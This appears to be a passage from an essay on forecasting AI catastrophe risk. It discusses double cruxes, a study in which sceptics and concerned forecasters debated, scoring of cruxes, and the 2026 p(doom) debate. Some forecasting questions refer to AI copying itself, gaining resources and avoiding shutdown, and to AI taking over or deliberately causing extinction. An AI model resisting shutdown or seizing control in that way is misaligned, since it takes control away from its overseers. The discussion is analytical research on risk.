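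If K's real objection were that a treaty would delay new medicines, proof that inspections work would not persuade K, and arguing about inspections would not resolve the two sides' disagreement.

The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for finding double cruxes. In outline:

1. The two people pick a disagreement, and each checks that they can imagine being wrong.
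2. They restate it in concrete terms, such as whether a particular government should sign a particular treaty.
3. Each separately lists the beliefs behind their view and marks those that would change it if they proved false.
4. They compare lists and look for a belief that matters to both and on which they disagree.
5. Each imagines learning that the other is right about it, and checks that their original view really would change.
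6. They investigate that belief, or treat it as the new disagreement and start again.

The fifth step is there because people often defend a view with reasons they could lose without giving it up.

The procedure works best for yes-or-no views. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance may have dozens of cruxes, and resolving any one of them would change that estimate a little.

### Maps of linked hypotheses

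Cruxes also depend on one another. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed hypotheses that divided safety researchers, such as whether AI will reach human-level ability in a sudden jump. Arrows in the diagram show which hypotheses bear on which others.

One part of the diagram is about whether the first AI with general human-level abilities will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. That could happen because people want to build agents, or because training produces one by accident. Someone who gives the first route a 50% chance and the second 80%, and thinks they are independent, would put the chance that at least one leads to an agent at 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%. If they learned that nobody wants to build agents, their estimate would fall only to 80%. Someone who also gives the first route 50% but the second only 10% would start at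 55% and fall to 10%.

Both people could list "Will anyone want to build agents?" as a crux, and both would give it 50%. The question matters much more to the second person, but a list doesn't show this because it doesn't connect the question to the other route. A diagram can also show that two cruxes share a cause. If AI systems that write better AI systems would also bring sudden gains in efficiency, someone who learns of both developments shouldn't count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

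The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and colleagues introduced in 2021, expanded Cottier and Shah's diagram into a model designed to hold probabilities. Once the numbers were filled in, a user could change one belief and see how the risk of catastrophe changed. But the model needs many numbers. A hypothesis with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, unless the modeller assumes a simple rule for how the causes combine.

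Diagrams also reflect the views of the people who draw them. Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers, including Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. An outsider who rejects one of those premises won't find that disagreement on their diagram.

### Scoring a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses two scores to decide which questions are most worth answering. Value of information measures how far the answer to a question should move one forecaster, while value of discrimination measures how far it should narrow the gap between two.

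Take two more imaginary forecasters, X and Y, and a crux that will turn out either true or false.

| Forecaster | Chance the crux is true | Catastrophe if true | Catastrophe if false | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Y | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Gap between them | | 40 points | 10 points | 19 points |

X has a 25% chance of going up 30 points and a 75% chance of going down 10, so the answer should move X by an average of 15 points, up or down. The same calculation for Y gives 1.8 points.

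X and Y disagree about the probability of the crux, so we use their average of 17.5%, which gives an expected gap of 0.175 × 40 + 0.825 × 10 = 15.25 points. The crux should therefore narrow the gap by 3.75 points, even though the gap would more than double if the crux came true. The crux counts as convergent, meaning it should reduce disagreement, because both forecasters think it is probably false.

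By the law of total probability, neither forecaster can expect their own estimate to change on average, but each can expect the other's to move closer. X, who gives the crux a 25% chance, expects Y's estimate to rise from 1% to an average of 2.5%. Y, who gives it a 10% chance, expects X's estimate to fall from 20% to an average of 14%. If they gave the crux the same probability, the expected gap between their estimates could not be less than the current 19 points. On this simple measure, a crux therefore narrows the gap only if forecasters disagree about how likely it is.

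The institute's own scores use logarithms, because many forecasters gave very low probabilities and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. The basic quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a new probability p with an old one q:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The divergence is the improvement in log score that someone who now believes p expects from reporting p instead of q. Let c be the probability of the crux, u the person's current probability of catastrophe, and u₁ and u₀ their probabilities if the crux is true or false. Then

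Value of information = c × KL(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × KL(u₀, u)

With base-10 logarithms, this is about 0.036 for X and 0.010 for Y. Rosenberg and colleagues also express each score as a share of the highest possible value, which belongs to a question that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux scores 17% of that maximum for X and 42% for Y. Y's share is higher, even though Y would move by fewer points, because Y had much less uncertainty to begin with.

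To measure the disagreement between two people who give probabilities a and b, the institute adds the divergences in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This works out as the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. Let D₁ and D₀ be the disagreement if the crux is true or false, and let w be the probability that corresponds to the geometric mean of the two people's odds on the crux. Then

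Value of discrimination = D − [w × D₁ + (1 − w) × D₀]

A positive value means the crux should bring the two people closer, and a negative value means it should move them further apart. D is infinite when one person says 0% and the other doesn't, so we can't use it for X and Y unless Y replaces the zero with a small positive number.

### From the tournament to a smaller study

The institute devised these scores after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters worked together on forecasts of threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, the figures were the 3% and 0.38% reported earlier.

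The experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with their dispute about extinction. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the institute tested these suspicions in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

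The study had two camps of 11 people each. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each given AI extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The concerned camp was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

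The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which everyone lives comfortably under AI control wouldn't count.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
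|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this slight convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and politicians had started to take notice. A fourth went from 65% to 55% after putting more weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The question didn't cover that outcome, so the estimate fell even though the person was no more hopeful about keeping control of AI.

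But the definition didn't explain the disagreement between the camps. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned camp's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### The best cruxes

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. The table gives the median answers to six of them, with the risk of catastrophe if the answer is yes and if it is no.

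| By 2030, will... | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
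| The median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solve one of several famous mathematical problems? | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| American growth average 4% a year? | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The figures in a row won't always be consistent with each other, because each median can come from a different person. Participants also revised their overall estimates during the study, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data page, so the same person's starting point can differ between questions.

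The METR question was the best convergent crux. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

For the pair with the median result, the effect was small. The sceptic, whom the institute calls Blake, put the risk at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and would hardly change the risk estimate either way. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it happened and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. Resolving the crux should remove 5.35% of their disagreement on the logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this to a gap that shrinks from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the two possible gaps directly, as we did for X and Y, gives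 21.7.

As with X and Y, most of the expected convergence comes from the crux turning out false. If years pass and nobody finds these abilities, concerned people will worry a little less. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if somebody did find them, but they thought that was very unlikely. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 wouldn't count as a yes, since a model might be able to hack into a company without being able to copy itself or survive a shutdown.

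For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people that camp already trusted would change their minds. The five researchers in the second row include Christiano, Soares and Shah. If three of them halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The question is therefore divergent. It should increase disagreement between the median pair by about 10%, because both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, which would leave the concerned person more worried than before.

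If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. Participants probably had this in mind, rather than simply copying their peers. But the two camps didn't much trust each other's reasoning.

Several questions that people often argue about turned out to be weak cruxes. Neither American growth of 4% a year nor a law requiring tests before companies release AI systems would change the median person's forecast in either camp. Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. The one question with a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, with no overlap between the camps. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe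 more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

One crux, a question about mathematics, already seems to have an answer. It covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two famous lists, both of which include the Riemann hypothesis. The proof of that hypothesis with AI in November 2026 appears to meet the condition, although a panel must judge how much the AI contributed. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned camp did. Based on their 2023 answers, the sceptics' views should barely change and the concerned camp should become slightly less worried. The proof therefore does almost nothing to settle the argument, even though it is one of the most impressive events on the list.

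### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps looked much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. These included AI or its misuse causing extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in typical wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the institute's finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

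| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics. Both camps also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned camp's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems widely.

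Although their totals are similar, the two camps disagree widely about what will happen as well as when. The sceptics' medians for the separate outcomes before 2100 add up to about 7.6%, and extinction is only 0.06 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest is a large fall in population or miserable lives, most often because people use AI to oppress others. The concerned camp gave a 12% chance to AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, several hundred times the sceptics' figure.

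### Conditional trees

The participants may have missed the best questions. The institute's 2024 study, *Conditional Trees*, searched more systematically. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Each answer became a branching point in a tree. The researchers then asked what would matter most next, assuming that the event had happened or that it hadn't.

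A tree can capture combinations that the 2023 study left out. Participants considered each crux alone, so the study doesn't show how they would react if METR found dangerous abilities and AI systems also began writing better AI systems without permission. The two surprises together might change a sceptic's forecast much more than the separate answers suggest, or hardly more than the first alone if it made the second likely.

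The interviews produced 75 questions. Based on forecasters' own conditional probabilities, the ones due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This suggests that the method finds better questions, but the popular questions were a weak baseline, since several popular topics had scored zero for the typical person in the 2023 study. A question can also be many times as informative as a poor one and still leave most of a disagreement unresolved.

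### Why so few people changed their minds

Lack of time is the least convincing explanation, at least for the sceptics, who spent about two working weeks on the project. In a survey at the end, each camp summarised the other's best arguments much as the other camp did. Still, people can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone finds it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The concerned camp spent less than half as many hours on the project, and only the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether the concerned camp could be.

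Arithmetic explains part of the sceptics' result. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their forecast later rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. One sceptic noticed this kind of problem after seeing perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They wrote, "maybe that means my forecast is too low," and multiplied it by ten. But arithmetic doesn't explain the concerned camp's result, because their estimates were high enough to fall a long way.

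Missing cruxes are harder to rule out. Each participant's best question captured a median of 5.3% of the maximum value of information in the concerned camp and 9.5% among the sceptics. Better questions may exist, or we may be unable to learn much about 2100 from anything that happens by 2030. Each camp also had only 11 people, so many of the rankings depend on chance. When the institute repeatedly resampled the participants, most of the order among the sceptics' lower-ranked cruxes turned out to be noise.

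The scores also assume that people can predict how they will react to news, and there are reasons to doubt that. The institute asked participants twice what the risk would be if two AI disasters happened, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than if the disasters didn't happen, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said new policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates because of new interest in policy.

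As with the scenarios for AI progress, people may picture different events when they read the same question. Given a question about an AI resisting shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine it holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the definition.

Different priors, the beliefs people held before considering the evidence, probably explain more. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would survive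 alongside something much cleverer than themselves. Eight weeks of discussion produced hardly any new facts that could favour one starting point over the other.

The camps also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Sceptics distrusted predictions of extinction that needed many steps, and concerned participants replied, as Soares had to Carlsmith, that survival was the outcome that needed many steps. The study can't cleanly separate this difference from the difference in priors, but it fits the cruxes. Sceptics would change their forecasts after a demonstration of dangerous AI but gave no weight to a theoretical solution to alignment, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2%.

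Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies with their opponents, but forecasters who disagree about human extinction can't run a study of it.

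Most of the cruxes will have answers by the end of 2030, and one camp may turn out to have forecast them much better. Rosenberg and colleagues don't settle how much we should then trust that camp's forecasts for 2100. The 2022 tournament provides some early evidence. When the institute scored the tournament's first questions in 2025, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been about the near future and how worried they were about the distant one.

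## What a shared probability can decide

Most cruxes won't have answers for years, and people have to make decisions about AI before then. Some of those decisions require only the total probability, so the differences between A, B and C don't matter for them.

### Bets, insurance and precautions

A, B and C would each pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI goes fine. Leaving aside interest and profit, an insurer who shared their forecast would charge at least $400 for a policy that pays $1,000 if AI doesn't go fine. The buyers and the insurer can make these deals without knowing each other's reasons for the 60% forecast.

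A total probability can also settle whether to take a precaution. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on emergency supplies that would save it $5 million if an AI-caused disaster cut off its food. The supplies are worth buying if the chance of such a disaster is above 20%, whether a cyberattack or a war would cause it.

In each case the gain depends only on whether the event happens, and the decision doesn't change the event's probability, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain. If the town's supplies were useful in a war but not after a cyberattack, the town would need a separate probability for each. The agreement on price may not last. After the treaty described earlier, A would pay 79 cents for the ticket, and C would be willing to sell it for 55.

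### Paying for better steering

Suppose a foundation can fund a programme, such as training inspectors for an AI treaty, that would raise P(S) by ten percentage points without changing the two conditional probabilities. The programme is meant to change the probability of a fine outcome, so knowing the current total is no longer enough to decide whether to fund it.

| Forecaster | P(S) with the programme | P(fine) with the programme | Change |
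|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.63 + 0.045 = 0.675 | +7.5 points |
| B | 0.3 | 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.6 | None |
| C | 0.3 | 0.12 + 0.455 = 0.575 | −2.5 points |

If the three sat on the foundation's board, A would vote for the programme, B would rather spend the money on something else, and C would vote against it even if it were free. The average of the changes they expect is a gain of about 1.7 points, which none of them expects.

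These figures again treat the gap between each person's conditional probabilities as the effect of steering. But A's 90% is the probability of a fine outcome in worlds where steering turns out to be effective, while the foundation needs to know how likely a fine outcome would be if it *made* steering effective. The two probabilities differ if people manage to steer mainly when AI is easy to handle anyway, as in this picture that A might have in mind.

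| Kind of AI | Chance | Chance that people steer it effectively | Chance that it goes fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to handle | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Hard to handle | 40% | 15% | 0% |

Effective steering then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. The AI is easy to handle in 0.54 of that 0.6, so P(fine given S) is 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%. If steering fails, the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.4 = 15%. These are A's original numbers, but here steering has no effect on the outcome. AI goes fine exactly when it is easy to handle, and effective steering is mostly a sign that it was easy, so the foundation's programme would not raise A's 60%.

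The foundation could find out which picture A has by asking how likely a fine outcome would be if AI were hard to handle but people steered it effectively anyway. Conditional forecasts in general have the same problem. Alexander's example is asking how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. If voters tend to throw out the governing party when the economy is weakening, crashes may often follow a change of party that didn't cause them.

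Steering that somebody funds may also have different effects from steering that would have happened anyway. For example, A may expect treaties to work because only badly frightened governments would sign one. A treaty that lobbyists persuaded reluctant governments to sign might do much less good.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

When A and C vote on the programme, they at least discover that they disagree. People can also agree on both the probability and the decision while disagreeing about nearly all the reasons for them, and a vote would not reveal that disagreement.

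Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Philippe Mongin argued that a shared preference should not count when people's reasons for it conflict. Unanimity is spurious when people agree on a choice because their differences in belief and their differences in values cancel out.

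Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country are eager for the bridge because they expect the neighbour's goods and methods to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to a way of life they treasure. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to build it.

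In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. As Qu summarises it, each expects to gain while the other loses. Suppose each is 90% sure of winning, and values victory at 1, death at −5 and a cancelled duel at 0. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from fighting, so both choose to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is badly overconfident.

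A law about AI could win support in the same way. Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would let AI systems own property and sign contracts under licence. M is 90% sure that the licences would keep humans in control, and wants that. N is 90% sure that the law would lead to AI autonomy, with AI systems running their own affairs, and wants that instead. Each gives the future they want a value of +1, the other future −1, and the absence of a law 0. M and N then make the same calculation:

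0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Both support the law. If a pollster asked how likely AI was to go fine under it, both would say 90%. A newspaper could report that they agree on the forecast and the policy, even though they expect and want opposite futures.

Now suppose they agree on the probability p that the law keeps humans in control. M expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and N expects 1 − 2p. These add up to zero. If p is above one half, only M expects to gain, and if it is below one half, only N does. So no shared belief would make both of them want the law.

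M's and N's beliefs differ greatly, but Mongin shows that much smaller differences are enough. Suppose two people want opposite outcomes, and one gives a treaty a 30% chance while the other gives it 20%. A scheme delivers the first person's favourite outcome if governments sign the treaty or if a die shows one or two, and the second person's favourite otherwise. The first person puts their own chance of success at 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓, or about 53%. The second puts theirs at 0.8 × ⅔, also about 53%, so both would choose the scheme over a coin toss. Legislators can reach a similar agreement without dice, because a long bill has plenty of room for clauses that each side expects to work in its favour.

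### Why a planner can't just combine everything

A planner might try to combine everyone's beliefs and values into one consistent view. This works when people accept the same probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under a mild unanimity condition, society's values must then be a weighted sum of individual values. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and separately Mongin, later found that the result doesn't hold when people's beliefs differ.

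Suppose the planner must be as consistent as a rational individual, with one set of probabilities and one set of values, and must also accept every choice that everyone prefers. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, the planner can meet these demands only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stricter unanimity condition, no such planner is possible.

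If the planner gives M's and N's values equal weight, human control and AI autonomy are each worth zero, so the law is worth nothing whatever its effects. If the law also has a side effect that M and N each value at −0.1, both still expect to gain 0.7, but the planner will reject it. The planner can accept the law only by giving more weight to M on both beliefs and values, or to N on both. A slight difference in weight is enough for this law, but a planner who must accept every scheme the two might agree on has to adopt one person's beliefs and values entirely.

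Gilboa and colleagues proposed in the duel paper that society should respect a unanimous choice only when everyone bases it on the same beliefs. The planner can then use one weighted average of people's probabilities and another of their values, and can reject both the duel and M and N's law.

But a shared probability can mislead even when people hold it for the same reason. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and an observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

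*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004 proposal can commit society to a unanimous preference that everybody would abandon after sharing their private information. Something like this could happen with AI if researchers at two companies have each seen a worrying test result that they can't publish. Each may assume their own result was a fluke and give the same low estimate of the risk. They would learn more by comparing results than by noticing that their estimates match.

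### The no-betting test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a test to tell a sound agreement from a disguised bet. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and they would all still prefer it under some single belief, even one that nobody holds. People who don't care either way don't count.

Two of their examples show the difference. In one, two traders have a dollar each. One thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars against each other, and each expects to finish with about $1.33. No single probability could make both of them expect a gain, so the bet fails the test.

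In the other, a computer scientist is 90% sure that a start-up would make $10 million, but doesn't want to risk the $1 million it needs. An investor who gives it a 30% chance puts up the money in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They may disagree as much as the duellists do, but the deal passes because it would suit both of them whether the chance of success were 30% or 90%, so neither is relying on the other's mistake.

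M and N's law fails, as the sums above show. By contrast, the two experts who both gave AI a 10% chance of killing over a million people could both support screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, even though one was thinking of a designed virus and the other of automated war. Suppose the first puts nine of the ten points on a virus, the second puts only one there, and screening would halve the risk from a virus. Screening would then cut the total risk by 4.5 points according to the first expert and by half a point according to the second. If it is cheap enough, both will support it, and either one's beliefs would justify both of them in doing so.

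The test is practical because applying it requires knowing what people want but not what they believe. It is also lenient, because the shared belief can lie outside the range of views in the group, on the grounds that if each person might be wrong, all of them might be. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong use a stricter version that requires a belief within that range. The stricter version seems better for AI policy. Under the lenient one, a policy could pass only on the assumption that superintelligence is impossible, even if all its supporters expect it soon.

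Failing the test doesn't make a policy bad. M and N's law might be excellent, but its supporters would need an argument for it other than that everyone wants it. The test doesn't help with the foundation's programme, because A and C disagree about that openly. Gilboa and colleagues designed the test mainly for trades that each person can accept or refuse. They note that a country deciding whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war must choose for everyone at once, and for such choices they point to the averaging in the 2004 paper. Most AI laws also involve choosing for everyone at once.

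People who are unsure of their beliefs often give a range instead of one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that this doesn't solve the problem. In its example, two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on events abroad. If events go one way, the first politician gains 30 and the second loses 70. If they go the other way, the first loses 70 and the second gains 30. Keeping the current policy gives both zero. Both think the probability of the first case could be anything from 20% to 80%.

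The first politician expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform if the probability is 80%, and the second expects the same gain if it is 20%. So neither is willing to say that the current policy is at least as good, and under a principle of respecting shared doubts, society couldn't say so either. Yet whatever happens abroad, one politician loses 70 from the reform and the other gains only 30, an average loss of 20 each if society values them equally. The two politicians have the same range of beliefs, but their doubts come from opposite ends of it.

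Kurata and Nakamura prove that always respecting such doubts would force society to ignore some people's values in most cases. They recommend respecting the doubts only where people's values don't conflict. Society's own beliefs must then include some average of each combination of beliefs that individuals find plausible.

### Acting together without agreeing on reasons

Taken too far, this argument would rule out most of politics, because people who vote for the same law rarely share a philosophy. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended what he called "incompletely theorised agreements". In one of his examples, people support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can pass a law without deciding which reason is right. Sunstein thought that this lets people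 with different principles live together. It also makes defeat easier to accept, because the losers don't have to renounce their deepest convictions.

One participant in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests asking people which AI policies they prefer instead of asking for their p(doom). The participant describes arguing with another person about the value of free speech and getting nowhere. When the two talked instead about specific mechanisms for social media, they soon agreed on what to do.

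In Sunstein's example, everyone who votes to protect a species wants it to survive and expects the law to help. They disagree only about why its survival is good, so their agreement passes the no-betting test. In Mongin's example, however, M and N expect their law to do opposite things, and one of them will be disappointed whatever it does. Asking people which policy they prefer would not have revealed this disagreement, because M and N prefer the same one.

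Even a sound agreement can break if the people in it have different reasons for agreeing. It is most at risk when somebody has to fill in the details, or when one side's reason disappears. Suppose one person wants to slow AI development to prevent extinction and another wants to slow it to protect jobs. A slowdown would give both what they want, but the government would then have to decide which systems to slow. The first person would exempt driverless lorries, while the second would start with them. If researchers later found a reliable way to align superintelligence, the first person might leave the coalition altogether.

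M and N would stop agreeing sooner, once they learned what the law does. Suppose early results are nine times as likely if the law keeps humans in control as if it leads to AI autonomy. M becomes almost certain that the law keeps humans in control. N's odds on human control go from 1 : 9 to 1 : 1, so N now expects no net benefit from the law and would oppose it after any further evidence in the same direction.

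If parliament could easily repeal the law, this might not matter much. M and N could agree to try it for two years, knowing that one of them would probably want to end it. If the law might hand over control permanently, they should compare reasons before they vote, because the one who later wants to end it may not be able to.

### The 2026 dispute over p(doom)

Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 started an argument about whether people should publish such probabilities. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected, like Gold, that the percentages lend authority to guesses. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) made the same complaint and added that company leaders use the numbers to justify building the technology themselves. In November, *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) accused AI forecasters of "illusory objectivity" and compared them to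 the people who used computer models in the 1970s to predict that overpopulation would cause collapse.

The critics also had trouble keeping track of which event and period each number covered. Shendruk gave the deadline for Hubinger's forecast as 2030, although Hubinger had written "within the next decade". Wright reported that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. The new figure of "greater than 10%" may not be the dramatic change of mind it appears to be, because existential risk is a broader event and the new figure is a lower limit for ten years only.

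In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford raises another objection, using a story from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's total demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about what form that computing would take in the 1980s and 1990s, and Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer. Even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they couldn't tell from it whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and game consoles.

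Someone who hears "60%" from A, B and C is in the same position as those planners. The figure could be exactly right and still not show whether to pay for treaty inspectors.

In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky suggests replacing p(doom) by asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Asking the same kind of question about fine outcomes would quickly separate our three forecasters. A would describe measures that make steering effective, B would say that steering policies make no difference, and C would ask who was going to do the steering. Others in the discussion pointed out that the question is vague about whose policy it means, and that no policy prevents extinction for certain. Anyone asking it would therefore have to say how low the risk must be for a policy to count as preventing extinction,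 which again requires a probability.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the probability but ask for more information alongside it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say one third, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. Lohn calls the one-sixth minimum Belief and the four-sixths maximum Plausibility, and the gap between them measures our ignorance.

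For AI, Lohn would have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A person's probability is then the evidence for the catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against. Someone with 0.25 for and 0.75 against gets 25%, but so does someone with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and the remaining 0.996 assigned to ignorance. Both should pay the same for a bet, but the second has far more reason to pay for research first. Lohn admits that the different rules for combining such answers can give strange and varied results. These two questions also don't cover routes or values, so A, B and C could answer both identically.

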